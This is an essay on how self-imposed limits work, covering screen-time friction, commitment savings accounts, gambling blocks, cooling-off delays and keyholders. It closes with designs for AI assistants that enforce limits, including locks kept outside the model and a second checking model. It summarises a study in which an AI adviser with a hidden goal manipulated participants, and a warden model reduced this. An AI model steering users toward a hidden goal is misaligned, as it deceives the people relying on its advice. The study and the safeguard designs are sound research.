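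The loss of study time is a different problem from the displacement seen with phone limits. The students may have counted an attentive hour in class as part of the day's work, rather than moving their phone use to the library. If so, measuring only phone use in lectures would make the limit look successful and miss the lost study time. Similarly, a student who asks an AI tutor for hints only might do fewer practice problems because each one takes longer, and so might learn less even if the tutor always kept to the limit.

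### When a limit increases use

Setting a time limit can make people spend longer on a site, according to a series of experiments described in *Are screen time limits backfiring?*, an article in the newsletter Techno Sapiens. In one five-minute task, participants chose how much time to allow themselves on Pinterest. Across the experiments, people who set limits spent more time than people who didn't, except when they picked the lowest option available.

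The researchers tested that exception in a final experiment. They randomly assigned people to choose a high limit of three to four minutes, a low limit of 10 to 40 seconds, or no limit. People with a low limit spent less time on the site than those without one. This makes it harder to argue that low limits had seemed to work only because people who weren't interested in the site had chosen them.

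A high limit may backfire because people treat it as an allowance. Shefrin and Thaler described guilt as a tax on consumption, and a limit can remove that tax on everything below it. Suppose someone would normally close a video site after 20 minutes because they start to feel bad about it. If they set a limit of 45 minutes, they may feel free to stay for the other 25. The limit adds friction only at 45 minutes, a point they would not normally have reached.

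This is consistent with the results from Phone Dashboard, where the surveys prompted people to set limits at their ideal level of use, and most set at least one limit below their previous use. A limit above someone's normal use can't reduce it, but they may treat the limit as permission to use more. When the person asks for a 45-minute limit on Sunday, an AI assistant that can see how long they usually spend on the site could tell them if the limit is above their normal use.

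The experiments are limited evidence about everyday use. A participant with five minutes to fill has fewer competing demands than someone at home, and one short task can't show what happens after several weeks with a limit. The newsletter's account is also a summary for general readers, so its findings are less certain than those of the trials described above. But these findings are a good reason not to assume that a loose limit does no harm.

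### When a limit is too weak

A limit can also leave people worse off if it penalises them but is too weak to change what they do. In *When Commitment Fails*, John studied a savings product in the Philippines. Clients agreed to pay in regular instalments and chose their own penalty for stopping. Of these clients, 55% defaulted and paid the penalty. John's data best fitted the explanation that people had chosen penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems.

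People who underestimate their own present bias would make this mistake. If an evening does 7 units of harm later, the right friction is 0.4 × 7 = 2.8, but someone who thinks their weight on the future is 0.7 when it is 0.6 would ask for 0.3 × 7 = 2.1. They would then push through the friction on every evening worth more than 6.3. They would have been better off skipping the evenings worth between 6.3 and 7, on which they suffer both the friction and the harm.

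Allcott and colleagues found a mild version of this error among phone users. People in the control group, who had neither limits nor a bonus, repeatedly underestimated how much they would use the six kinds of app, by about six minutes a day, or 4%, even though the surveys had just reminded them of their recent use. An error of that size wouldn't ruin most limits, but it is an average, and people with a stronger bias may underestimate their use by more.

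Someone who fails to keep a phone limit usually loses only a few seconds to waiting or clicking, but can lose much more when money is at stake, as in John's experiment. If a limit only requires effort to bypass, an enforcer can therefore start with a little and require more if the person keeps pushing through. Starting with a small cash penalty is riskier, because each failure takes money from someone the limit hasn't helped.

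### Who benefits, and for how long

Many of these results come from people who wanted to change. HabitLab's users had found the extension on their own, and one sec's users had chosen to install an app that gets in their way. Friction may be less effective for people who haven't made that choice. *Digital Addiction* is the main exception, since its advertisements didn't mention phones. But it still excluded anyone who didn't complete two early surveys or already used another app to limit their phone use.

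The trials are also short. The one sec study lasted six weeks, the SwitchTube trial lasted three, and the Phone Dashboard limits were available for 12. Over longer periods, people can weaken the limit itself. By their 200th choice, 73% of HabitLab's long-term users had switched to no intervention. A hard intervention shortens a visit by 64 seconds, so even if the other 27% had all chosen one, visits would have been only about 17 seconds shorter on average.

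The evidence from Phone Dashboard suggests that easy limits also help people with serious problems, though the friction calculation might seem to imply that they help only people with mild ones. In the surveys, people who had scored higher on addictive phone use at the start reported larger benefits. Someone who uses their phone far too much has strong urges, but they probably also pick it up dozens of times a day for no particular reason, and a small obstacle can prevent much of that use.

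A limit that is easy to bypass works well when the harm builds up from many small losses. Suppose a person faces nine bored evenings, each of which would do 2 units of harm overall, and one binge that would do 10. Friction that stops only the bored evenings prevents 18 of the 28 units, or 64%. If the tenth evening is instead one on which a gambler would lose their savings, a harm of 200 units, the same friction still stops nine temptations out of ten but prevents only 18 of 218 units, or about 8%. A record of how often the limit worked would look identical in both cases, so an enforcer also needs to know how bad the worst evening could be.

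## How strict a limit can be before people abandon it

A gambler who could lose their savings in one evening seems to need a limit they can't get past. But people can abandon whatever enforces a limit, for example by uninstalling a blocker or declining to renew it, and they then lose its protection on dangerous evenings as well as mild ones. A strict limit also causes problems for people who keep it, because it blocks a lecture they need for an exam along with the comedy clips.

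### When the softer limit prevents more

Abandonment can cancel out the benefit of a stricter limit. Suppose each user of a blocker would lapse ten times a month without it.

| | Soft limit | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of lapses it stops for people who keep it | 40% | 90% |
| Share of users who keep it | 80% | 30% |
| Lapses prevented per person who started | 3.2 | 2.7 |

The soft limit prevents 10 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 3.2 lapses for each person who started, and the hard limit prevents 10 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 2.7. The hard limit would prevent more lapses than the soft one if more than about 36% of users kept it. These are averages, though, and someone who would keep either limit avoids nine lapses with the hard one and four with the soft one.

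Counting lapses also treats them all as equally bad. Suppose nine of the ten lapses do 2 units of harm each, the tenth does more, and the soft limit stops only mild ones. The soft limit then prevents 8 units of harm for each person who keeps it, or 6.4 per person who started. If the tenth lapse does x units of harm, the hard limit prevents 0.9 × 0.3 × (18 + x) per person who started, which is more than 6.4 when x is above about 5.7. So even a limit that 70% of people abandon can prevent more harm than the soft one, if the worst lapse is about three times as bad as an ordinary one. This assumes that the people who would have the worst lapses are as likely as everyone else to keep the hard limit. If they are more likely to abandon it, the hard limit may lose its advantage.

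Real figures for the second row of the table are hard to find. The Phone Dashboard experiment can't provide them, because it paid people to keep the app installed.

### Why a simple cap can be the best limit

The table also leaves out the real needs that a strict limit blocks. Someone who sets a rule on Sunday can foresee that they will be tempted, and that on some evenings they will have a good reason to watch more, but they can't list all those reasons in advance. Economists call this the trade-off between commitment and flexibility. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out which options such a person should leave open to their later self.

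Their model is about spending and saving, but it can also describe someone dividing four free hours between videos and everything else, including sleep. Let c be the time spent on videos and k the time left over. U and W are the values of each, and θ is how much the videos are worth that evening, with an average of 1. On Sunday the person wants their later choices to make this as large as possible, on average:

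θ × U(c) + W(k)

On Tuesday they know what θ is, but present bias makes them maximise this instead:

θ × U(c) + β × W(k)

The person agrees with their earlier self about how much a lecture or a concert matters, and differs only in giving less weight to what comes later. If an enforcer could observe θ, it could allow exactly the right amount of time each evening. But in the model only the person knows θ, and on Tuesday they have a motive to exaggerate it. So the enforcer can only remove some options in advance and let the person choose among the rest.

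Amador and colleagues prove that the best set of options always includes a cap on spending, which they express as a minimum amount of saving. Under a condition on how needs vary, the cap is the only limit the person requires, and they can spend freely up to it.

To see why, suppose β is 0.6 and θ never goes above 2. On an evening when θ is 0.9, the person chooses as much video as they would have wanted on Sunday for an evening when θ was 1.5, because 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5. That is too much for this evening, but it would be right for some other evening. When θ is above 1.2, they choose more than they would have wanted on Sunday for any evening. Leaving those choices open has no benefit, so the cap should rule them out.

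The best cap is in fact a little stricter than that. If θₚ is the value of θ at which the person first runs into the cap, then:

θₚ ÷ β = the average θ on evenings when the person runs into the cap

The cap should be the amount the person would want, on reflection, for a typical evening when they would hit it. Suppose θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and U and W are logarithms, so that each extra minute is worth less than the one before. The best cap is then 141 minutes.

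| Evening | Best amount, judged on Sunday | Amount chosen with no limit | Amount chosen with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little worth watching (θ = 0.5) | 80 minutes | 109 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Average (θ = 1) | 120 minutes | 150 minutes | 141 minutes |
| Most worth watching (θ = 2) | 160 minutes | 185 minutes | 141 minutes |

The cap has no effect on the first evening, and on the last it cuts 19 minutes that the person would have been right to use. It still gives the best average result. Because it stops the person on 57% of evenings, even a well-chosen cap may feel restrictive quite often. The cap should be lower if present bias is stronger. If β were 0.4, the best cap would be 133 minutes and would stop the person on three evenings in four.

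### When a simple cap isn't enough

This result depends on larger needs not becoming rare too quickly. With β at 0.6, a need that is 1% larger can be at most about 3.5% less common. If larger needs become rare faster than that, the person can do better by also removing some options below the cap. They might allow themselves up to half an hour or exactly two hours, with nothing in between. People who would have chosen an amount in the gap then have to choose half an hour or two hours instead. If smaller needs are much more common, more people move down than up, and the gap does more good than harm.

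Another possibility is to allow extra time but attach a penalty that benefits nobody, which economists call money burning. Typing 46 arrow keys to unlock a site is a small example. Amador and colleagues show that when their condition holds, the best limit never includes such a penalty. In that case, a firm cap that the person keeps is better than a cap with a tedious override. When the condition fails, a tedious override may be worth having. The result doesn't apply to friction that changes how tempted the person is, because the model treats β as fixed.

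Flexibility is worth having only if real needs differ by enough compared with the strength of the temptation. In a simpler version of the model with only two levels of need, the person should allow themselves the same amount every evening if β is no higher than the lower need divided by the higher one. With β at 0.6 and needs of 1 and 1.5, the ratio is 0.67, so one fixed amount is best. With needs of 1 and 2, the ratio is 0.5, so the person should leave themselves a choice.

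At the other extreme, some needs may be so large that any cap would be a mistake. Amador and colleagues give an example in which needs have no upper bound, very large ones are fairly common, and the best policy is no limit at all. Someone who locks their whole phone faces a version of this problem, because they might need to call an ambulance. They can exempt emergency calls, but they may not think of every exception they will need.

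The enforcer may also be able to check a need, which the original model rules out. Halac and Yared, in *Commitment vs Flexibility with Costly Verification*, show that if checking is easy enough, the best arrangement is a cap with an escape clause. The person can do as they like up to the cap, and if it holds them back enough, they can ask for a check and get whatever amount their need justifies. An AI assistant that can see a course timetable might easily check a claim about an exam. The argument for an escape clause is weaker for a claim to have had a terrible day, because that is much harder to check.

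The model also assumes that people know how biased they are and that they can't quit. Experiments with savings accounts show what happens when neither assumption holds.

### Do people want strict limits?

*Which Early Withdrawal Penalty Attracts the Most Deposits to a Commitment Savings Account?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 495 American adults divided $50, $100 or $500 between two accounts. They could withdraw from the "Freedom Account" at any time after the first week. Theychose a date up to a year away for the "Goal Account", and withdrawing before that date cost 10% or 20% of the amount withdrawn, or was impossible, depending on their group. The Freedom Account paid 22% interest so that few people would gain by withdrawing money to pay off a credit card.

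When both accounts paid the same interest, stricter versions of the Goal Account attracted more money.

| Rule on early withdrawals | Share put in the Goal Account at 22% interest | Share at 23% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% penalty | 39% | 58% |
| 20% penalty | 45% | 61% |
| None allowed | 56% | 60% |

Some people may have put money in the Goal Account because they thought the researchers wanted them to, but each person saw only one version, so that wouldn't explain why the strictest version was the most popular. Beshears and colleagues conclude that some participants knew they had a self-control problem and wanted firm help with it. Banning withdrawals attracted about as much extra money as raising the interest rate by one percentage point.

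When the Goal Account paid more than the Freedom Account, strictness made almost no difference to how much people put in. The researchers think the higher rate also attracted people who wanted the interest but not the restriction, and that those people put in less as the rule got stricter. Other rewards for adopting a limit could have a similar effect. A discount on a strict blocking app, for example, would probably attract some users who don't want to be blocked.

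In a second experiment with 550 people, those offered the strict account again put more of their money in it (54%) than those offered the account with a 10% penalty put in theirs (46%). Even when people could use both, they put more in the strict account (34%) than in the other (16%).

The least successful version was meant to combine strictness with flexibility. It allowed early withdrawals only in a financial emergency, but people judged for themselves whether they had one. They were supposed to type "I attest that I have a financial emergency" before withdrawing, though the website accepted any text. This account attracted 45% of the money, significantly less than the strict one.

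The emergency version also did little to keep the money in place. Beshears and colleagues gave about half the participants the split they had chosen and put all of the others' money in the Freedom Account. After 100 days, people with a strict account had kept about 13 percentage points more of their money than similar people without one. For the emergency version, the difference was close to zero, though the margin of error was too wide to rule out a moderate effect. An AI assistant that lifts a limit whenever its user reports an emergency would have much the same weakness.

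These results are good evidence that some people want hard limits, but people also protected themselves from too much strictness by leaving, on average, about half the money where they could reach it. They had also just received the money, and would probably be more careful about locking up their wages.

### Locked accounts that people stopped using

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin tested a hard limit on withdrawing savings. They worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 of its clients an account they couldn't draw on until they reached a date or a total they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest. Clients could get their money early only by documenting an emergency, for instance with a hospital bill, and nobody did so in the first six months.

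About 28% of the clients opened a locked account. After a year, total savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to receive the offer, including those who turned it down, than among those in a control group. The gain equals about 80% of average savings before the experiment, but it was only marginally significant and was statistically indistinguishable from the gain in a third group, which bank staff had visited to encourage saving in ordinary accounts. However, clients offered the locked account were about 6 percentage points more likely to have increased their savings than those who only got encouragement, and this measure is less sensitive to a few large savers.

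The account had strict rules on withdrawals but didn't require deposits. Of the 62 people who had chosen to lock their money until they reached a certain total, only six had reached it after a year. Half of all the accounts never received another deposit and still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos, so their owners had little money stuck there. They had abandoned the plan without breaking any rule. A student with a hard block on getting full answers from an AI tutor could do the same by no longer using the tutor.

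Those who got to the end, though, almost always renewed. By the end of the year, 110 accounts had reached their chosen date, and the owners of 109 renewed them, as did all six who had reached their target amount. Some may have found it easier to leave the money where it was, but the renewals suggest that a hard limit with an end date needn't put people off hard limits.

### Choosing one's own strictness badly

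In John's experiment, most of the people who chose their own penalty for missing savings deposits paid it. She recruited 913 people and offered half of them this penalty account, so her experiment also shows what happened to those who turned it down. She offered a quarter of the group a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested, and the rest got only an ordinary account.

| | Account with a penalty for missed deposits | Locked account |
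|---|---|---|
| Share who accepted | 27% | 42% |
| Extra savings per person offered it | 429 pesos | 148 pesos |
| Share of users who completed the plan, or made any deposit after opening | 45% completed the plan | 21% made another deposit |

The penalty account, the more demanding of the two, attracted fewer people than the locked account but raised savings almost three times as much per person offered it, even after subtracting the penalties. This is the opposite of the result in the invented example. If the offers affected only those who accepted them, the penalty account raised savings by about 1,590 pesos per user, and the locked account by about 350. The penalty account required regular deposits, while the locked account restricted withdrawals, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strictness. But it shows that an enforcer can't assume a gentler limit will do more good just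 because more people will accept it.

Results also varied widely around the average. Most users of the penalty account either paid every instalment or stopped straight after opening it. Those who defaulted lost 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage, and few had gained much from the plan first. John thinks bad luck is unlikely to explain the defaults, because financial shocks would have hit people at different points in their plans, but more than half defaulted immediately.

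John's data also support the explanation that some people only partly understood their own self-control problems. She measured this understanding by combining people's observed tendency to reverse plans with how much temptation they said they felt. Among people with similar tendencies to reverse plans, those more aware of the problem were less likely to open the account, but those who did chose higher penalties and defaulted less often. People who only partly understood the problem were more likely to sign up, choose too small a penalty and then pay it. A request for a limit is therefore poor evidence that its strictness suits the person asking.

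In the experiment by Beshears and colleagues, by contrast, people who knew about their self-control problems probably drove the demand for strict accounts. The two results are compatible because the strictest Goal Account didn't allow early withdrawals. Someone who underestimated their own temptation couldn't break the rule and pay a penalty. In John's experiment they could, so people who knew themselves well had reason to be wary.

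John reviewed earlier experiments with commitment contracts and found that often well under half the people who signed up followed through. In one study in the Philippines, smokers put their own money into an account and lost it if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Offering the account raised the chance of quitting by 3 percentage points, but 66% of those who signed up failed the test and lost an average of 277 pesos. Some of them may still have benefited from trying. John notes one exception, a workplace experiment in which the stakes were large and workers set themselves cautious targets. People setting their own limits might likewise do well to choose a modest rule and make it firm.

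### When a hard limit is worth its cost

A hard limit makes most sense when one lapse can do great harm and people rarely have a good reason to break the limit. Gambling meets both conditions for many people who have had a problem with it. They could lose thousands of pounds in a night, and they rarely have a good reason to bet right away. A strict scheme may do more good than a milder one even if many people leave it, because it prevents large losses for those who stay. But any extra harm to people who leave for unlicensed casinos counts against it.

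For a video site, the two conditions usually favour a looser limit. A late night means some lost sleep, and the person may need the site for a lecture, so a block on all use is likely to be too strict. A cap on evening viewing would fit the model of Amador and colleagues better. The person could also block the site completely only after midnight, when they rarely need it and their viewing does the most harm. In the savings experiments, too, people willingly put about half their money under a strict rule when they could leave the rest free.

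Limits should also be stricter for people who are more biased. Beshears and colleagues calculate that the best penalty for early withdrawals is roughly 1 − β, the same fraction as in the earlier friction calculation. American retirement accounts charge 10%, which would suit someone with a β of 0.9. For every dollar that households under 55 paid into these accounts in 2010, they withdrew 20 cents early and paid the penalty, and withdrew another 21 cents under exemptions from it.

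If one penalty has to cover everyone, Beshears and colleagues think it should be set for the most biased people, because they lose the most without it. A personal limit only has to suit one person, and an AI assistant can use that person's record to judge how strict it should be. Someone who has overridden a soft limit on eight of the last ten evenings, and regretted it each time, has better evidence for choosing a hard one than someone who only feels determined.

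A block is generally better than a fine for people who are unsure how strong their temptation will be, since they may set the fine too low. If the block is too strict, they lose some worthwhile evenings, but few if it ends soon. A fine is better when a block could keep someone from meeting a serious need. For example, someone who locks away money they might need for medicine could still get it by paying the fine.

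An assistant could also offer a soft limit to anyone about to give up a hard one. In the invented example, 70 of every 100 people abandoned the hard limit. Suppose 35 of them accepted the soft limit instead and kept it, each avoiding four lapses a month. The average across all 100 people would rise from 2.7 lapses avoided a month to 4.1, compared with 3.2 for the soft limit alone. But some of the 30 who would otherwise have kept the hard limit would also accept the offer, and each of them would avoid five fewer lapses a month. Starting with the hard limit and offering the soft one later would still prevent more lapses than starting with the soft limit, as long as fewer than 18 of the 30 switched.

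## Delays, outside keyholders and rules for changing the rule

Someone who asks to replace a hard limit on watching videos with a soft one may have found the hard limit unworkable, or may just want to watch videos tonight. An enforcer that asks for their reasons often can't check the answer. It can instead delay every request to loosen a limit, whatever the reason. Passing urges often fade during the wait, while people usually still want the changes they have thought through.

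### Tighten now, loosen later

Several services already work this way. They treat a request to tighten a limit differently from a request to loosen it. In full, the procedure is:

1. A request to tighten the limit applies immediately.
2. The enforcer logs a request to loosen it and keeps the old limit in force.
3. A fixed wait begins, known as a cooling-off delay.
4. When the wait ends, the enforcer asks the person to confirm.
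5. If they confirm, the looser limit applies. Otherwise the request lapses.

Beeminder, a goal-tracking service that charges users who fall behind, explains its version in *What is the akrasia horizon?* (akrasia means acting against one's own better judgement). In Britain, the Gambling Commission's *Definition of deposit limits in the Remote Gambling and Software Technical Standards* gives the rule for online gambling accounts, in wording that took effect on 30 September 2026. The regulator's code on *Self-exclusion* covers people who block themselves from a gambling company. Monzo's *Managing your gambling spend* describes the bank's optional block on card payments to gambling companies.

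| Limit | To tighten it | To loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Beeminder goal | Applies at once | Takes effect after seven days |
| Deposit limit on a British gambling account | Applies at once | Wait at least 24 hours, then confirm |
| Monzo's gambling block | Turn it on in the app at any time | Wait between two days and a year (the customer picks the length in advance), then switch it off |
| Self-exclusion from a British gambling company | Applies at once | Finish a minimum term of six to 12 months, ask by phone or in person, then wait one more day |

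Beeminder's delay covers lowering a target, taking a break, quitting and reducing the money at stake. According to Beeminder's *How do I change my goal?*, users who want to make a goal harder immediately have to use the graph editor, because the simpler control delays every change by a week.

Self-exclusion stays in place for at least seven years after the chosen term ends, unless the person asks to gamble again. The Gambling Commission says companies don't have to judge whether that person should return. The phone call is for checking that they have thought about it and for starting the one-day wait. This part of the code is good practice and not a licence condition, so a company can use another method if it can justify it.

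GamStop, the national scheme, offers exclusions of six months, one year, five years, or five years with automatic renewal, according to Lottery Daily's *Gamstop hits all targets since inception as charity prepares for new chapter* (2025). Gamstop (2026) reported 614,738 people on the register in July, more than half of them on five-year exclusions.

### What counts as loosening

In the Gambling Commission's *Autumn 2023 consultation* (2025), some respondents pointed out that gamblers could avoid the wait for a higher limit by setting a new limit over a different period. Someone with a limit of £20 a day might replace it with £100 a week and deposit all £100 that night. The Commission replied that companies should treat a change like this, or the removal of a limit, as an increase. Until the wait is over, the most restrictive limit applies.

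A change purely tightens a limit only if the current limit already allows everything the new one would. Otherwise, the person can do only what both limits allow until the wait ends. Someone who moves their free evening from Friday to Tuesday therefore loses Friday at once and gets Tuesday only after the wait, which is a small drawback of the rule.

A person could also change a request while it is pending, for example by asking for ten more minutes on Monday and raising it to three hours just before the wait ends. MariBank's *What happens if I submit another transfer limit request* describes a remedy for bank transfer limits, in which each new request for an increase starts a new 12-hour wait, while a reduction below the existing limit applies immediately.

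Whoever enforces a limit can also loosen it. Some gambling companies switched customers from a cap on total deposits to a cap on deposits minus withdrawals, so a person who withdrew £50 could deposit £50 more than their limit. Customers complained, and since 30 September 2026 only a cap on total deposits can be called a "deposit limit". An AI company could cause the same problem by changing how its assistant interprets saved limits without asking the people who set them.

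The asymmetric rule is also based on the assumption that people are only ever tempted to loosen their limits. Someone with an eating disorder may feel an urge to lower their calorie limit, and someone who has just had a bad night may set a year-long block and regret it hours later. In a discussion among Beeminder users, *Should Beeminder support cancelling bad goals?*, one person wanted to check a new goal's settings before pressing a button to lock it. That would let people correct mistakes without letting them quit on day six. It wouldn't help someone whose impulse is to tighten the limit, so in that case the wait should apply to changes in both directions.

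### How long the wait should be

Beeminder chose a one-week delay because of a study in which people ordering groceries for the next day bought more ice cream and fewer vegetables than people ordering for the following week. Beeminder says the rest was "raw guesswork", now backed by years of experience. When it introduced the rule, it called the evidence scant.

The Gambling Commission thinks a 24-hour wait is long enough for people to reflect, and worries that a much longer one would lead them to avoid setting limits or remove them completely. For self-exclusion it wants at least six months because, according to its *Self-exclusion in social responsibility*, people generally need that long to deal with problem gambling. So the right wait depends partly on whether the limit is meant to outlast an urge or give someone time to recover.

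The time of day a wait ends may matter as much as its length. If the person asks at nine on Tuesday evening to be allowed videos again, a 24-hour wait ends at nine on Wednesday evening, when they may be just as tired and tempted. If it ended at noon, the evening would still be hours away, so they would probably see it as they did on Sunday and not confirm the change.

The chance to confirm should also expire. If it stays open for weeks, people can make a request on a calm day and save it for when they want to get past the limit. The Gambling Commission saw a related risk in alerts that tell people they are close to a limit, which might prompt them to ask for an increase before they reach it. It decided not to recommend such alerts for now.

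Delays are better for changing a rule than for granting exceptions to it. Someone who wants to change a limit permanently loses only a day or a week of the new arrangement by waiting. But a delay can make an exception useless when the need is real and urgent. A lecture that becomes available on Thursday doesn't help a student whose exam is on Wednesday.

Monzo lets customers choose how long they must wait to turn off its gambling block, but published figures on their choices conflict. GamCare's *Monzo blocks £9 million in gambling transactions in 2024 alone* (2024) says that after Monzo introduced longer waits, 41% of users chose the maximum of 12 months and the average rose from three months to ten. Focus Gaming News' *Monzo sees rise in use of gambling block function in the UK* says 75% chose 48 hours. If so, the average couldn't be much above three months even if everyone else chose 12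 months, so the figures must describe different groups. GamCare's may cover only customers who used the new options.

### How many requests people drop

The best test of a delay would be the share of requests that people abandon before it ends, but nobody seems to have published that figure. SBC News (2020) reported that about 8% of customers who had turned on Monzo's block later turned it off, when this required waiting 48 hours and talking to staff. The other 92% include people who asked to turn it off and then changed their minds, people who never asked, and people who had only just turned it on.

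The official statistics on self-exclusion don't answer the question either. The Gambling Commission asks schemes how many people removed their exclusion after the 24-hour wait, so its figures leave out abandoned requests. Even a full count of those would need careful interpretation. A student who asked for access to a lecture on Tuesday might drop the request on Thursday because the exam is over, and the log entry would look the same as if the student had resisted temptation.

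### Giving someone else the key

A keyholder is another person or body that has to agree before the enforcer lifts a limit. A friend might choose the passcode for someone's phone limits, or referee a money pledge by deciding whether the person kept their word. Unlike a timer, a friend can make an exception for a real emergency. Many people would also rather skip a video than ask a friend for the code at eleven at night, so the embarrassment of asking can hold back a strong urge that a few clicks wouldn't stop.

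The arrangement also burdens the friend, who may be asleep when the need is real. The person gives up some privacy, and a controlling partner could abuse the power to refuse. A referee may know only what the person tells them. The referee shouldn't receive the money if the person fails, because they'd then profit from a harsh verdict, as the friend in Bryan and colleagues' running contract would. Most friends, though, are probably more likely to let a failure pass than to judge it harshly.

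Professional keyholders give way as well. When Monzo (2018) launched its gambling block, customers had to talk to staff before the 48-hour wait began, and staff might ask whether their situation had changed. The Financial Ombudsman Service settles complaints against British financial companies. Its ruling *DRN-3384239* describes how one customer, Mr F, asked Monzo on the evening of 6 July 2020 to lift the block immediately. The next day he told staff that he had never turned it on and wanted to bet on a football match that evening. A member of staff asked why it was urgent, then waived the rest of the wait, and Mr F lost over £750.

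An investigator recommended £200 in compensation, but the ombudsman rejected the complaint. He reasoned that Mr F still wanted to gamble 18 hours after first asking, so another 30 hours might have made no difference. But the full wait would have kept the card blocked until the evening after the match. Mr F might have found another way to pay, though he said other banks had refused to lift their blocks that day.

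Five weeks later he asked again, to bet on another match. By then Monzo knew that he had a gambling problem and passed him to a specialist team. The specialist explained what the wait was for and asked some questions. They then agreed to remove the block because they believed they had applied enough friction and didn't want to press him further.

Monzo has since taken this decision away from its staff. Monzo's *We've improved our gambling block* tells customers that "we can't speed it up for you". Customers can also write a note about why they turned the block on, which the app shows them at the start and end of the wait. GamCare says 8,500 people have written one, though it doesn't say how many then kept the block.

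A friend can use the same idea. On Sunday, the two of them can agree that the friend will always send the code at noon the day after a request, whatever the reason. The friend then doesn't have to decide whether Tuesday's story is true, and a refusal is less personal.

### A fixed number of exceptions

For needs that can't wait a day, the person can give themselves a fixed number of overrides, say two a month, to use immediately and without explanation. This limits the number of lapses and gives the person a reason to save overrides, since using one tonight leaves fewer for later.

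In the running example, watching on a bored evening is worth +0.8 at the time. An override that lets the person watch a vital lecture later in the month is worth 0.6 × (12 − 7) = 3, seen from tonight. If p is the chance that they will need tonight's override for such a lecture, they have reason to save it when:

p × 3 > 0.8

This is true when p is above about 27%. On the last day of the month, p is almost zero, so the person might as well use any remaining overrides on comedy clips. Letting people carry over a few unused overrides would reduce that incentive. The allowance can also fail if the person uses both overrides in the first week and has none left when the exam comes.

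Beeminder users can earn something like an allowance. In April 2026, Beeminder pointed out that someone who is more than a week ahead on a goal can stop work on the same day they ask to quit, because the surplus lasts until the change takes effect. It conceded that anyone with the discipline to stay a week ahead wouldn't need Beeminder.

An allowance counts evenings, however, and doesn't measure how bad they are, so it suits a video site much better than gambling.

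### An exit that always works but leaves a record

A person may still face an emergency after using up their allowance. An emergency exit opens immediately every time but records each use. It protects people from harm caused by the lock, and gives them less reason to uninstall the tool that enforces the limit when they urgently need something it blocks.

A person can use the emergency exit just as easily on a bored evening. As the savings experiments suggest, an exit that accepts any claimed emergency may restrain people very little. Requiring proof would be stricter, but proof takes time, so the exit won't always work in a real emergency. The restraint has to come from the record instead. If the assistant shows the person the month's emergencies when they plan the next week on Sunday, they'll find it harder to believe that four evenings of comedy clips were urgent.

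A limit that is lifted temporarily should also return automatically. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-4371818*, a Monzo customer, Mr T, asked in July 2022 for his gambling block to be lifted temporarily so that he could buy a game on his phone. He promised to put the block back afterwards. It didn't go back on immediately, though Monzo restored it a short time later. If the block had been set to return automatically after one purchase, its return wouldn't have depended on his promise.

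Some limits don't need this kind of exit. Hardly anyone has to place a bet in an emergency, so a gambling block can do without one, provided there is a way to correct payments it stops by mistake.

### Keeping the lock outside the model

A plea can change what a language model writes, but it can't change a clock in a separate program. A company that builds an AI assistant can therefore put the limit, the pending requests and the number of overrides left into ordinary software that controls the browser. The model could ask this program to do only four things:

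- tighten the limit;
- log a request to loosen it;
- use an override, if the person has any left;
- open the emergency exit for ten minutes and record it.

The program would have no command for shortening the wait or editing the record. If the person persuades the model at nine on Tuesday evening, it can't cancel the limit immediately. It can log a request, tell the person they can confirm it at noon on Thursday, show them the note they wrote on Sunday and mention that they have one override left. The person can still abuse the override, but each use is brief and recorded.

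The model still has to turn an ordinary sentence into one of these commands, and it could log a request to end the limit when the person only wanted one evening off. To catch such mistakes, the program should show the exact change on screen before logging it. It should also check whether the change loosens the limit by comparing what the old and new limits allow, instead of relying on the model's description.

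The software can also include exceptions that the person agreed beforehand. If they list their lecturer's channel on Sunday, the program can open it without consulting the model. An exception for "anything I need for an exam" is more flexible but requires judgement, so the person could get past the limit with a false story. The program can limit the damage by opening one video at a time.

Separate software is less useful when a student has asked for hints only, because there is no site to lock. Instead, a second model could check each draft before the student sees it. It would receive the student's original instruction and the draft, but none of the student's arguments, and decide whether the draft gives away the solution. A second model could also decide on exceptions to a website limit, using the rule, the record and any facts that software has checked.

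This adds a little delay and expense to each reply, and the second model may refuse a reasonable exception because it has too little information. The user's plea can also reach the second model through the first model's summary. If the summary states that the user has an exam tomorrow, the second model cannot distinguish the user's claim from an established fact. The summary should label the claim as unverified or leave it out.

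No study seems to have tested a model that decides on exceptions without seeing the person's plea for one. The nearest evidence is from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), which studied how to protect people from manipulation by an AI system. Its 120 participants discussed four decisions with an AI adviser, such as which fund to invest in. In two of them, the adviser had a hidden goal, and it steered people towards that goal 65.4% of the time. The figure fell to 30.4% when a second model, the "warden", which was weaker than the adviser, read the conversation and privately warned participants about manipulation.

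The warden also lowered the rate of good decisions by 8.6 percentage points when the adviser was honest, partly because it misclassified ordinary discussion of job candidates as steering. When an honest adviser asked for access to a folder, though, people with a warden typically offered something narrower, such as particular files. A second model might likewise suggest opening just the lecture instead of the whole video site.

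These results support the general idea that a second model can detect pressure that someone in the conversation misses. But the warden guarded people against an AI system, whereas here the person is arguing for something they openly want. The warden also read the whole conversation and could only give advice, so the experiment didn't test whether hiding the plea from the model helps or how well a model would control a lock.

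### The routes that stay open

All these arrangements work only where the enforcer has control. Monzo's gambling block covers card payments coded as gambling, and the bank says that payments with the wrong code get through. Customers can remove another of its blocks, on payments to a single merchant, at any time without waiting, according to Monzo's *How blocks work*. An AI assistant's lock has similar gaps, since someone who owns the laptop can usually uninstall the software, use their phone or open another assistant.

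The friction that a person faces is therefore never more than that of the easiest way round:

friction = the smaller of (friction of the lock, friction of going elsewhere)

Suppose a person can't get an immediate exception on their laptop but can fetch their phone with only 0.3 units of effort. On a bored evening they are willing to make up to 0.8 units of effort, so they fetch the phone. Extending the laptop's wait from a day to a week wouldn't change that. Leaving the phone with a flatmate on weekday evenings might, if it raised the effort from 0.3 to 1.

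## How firmly the assistant should hold out

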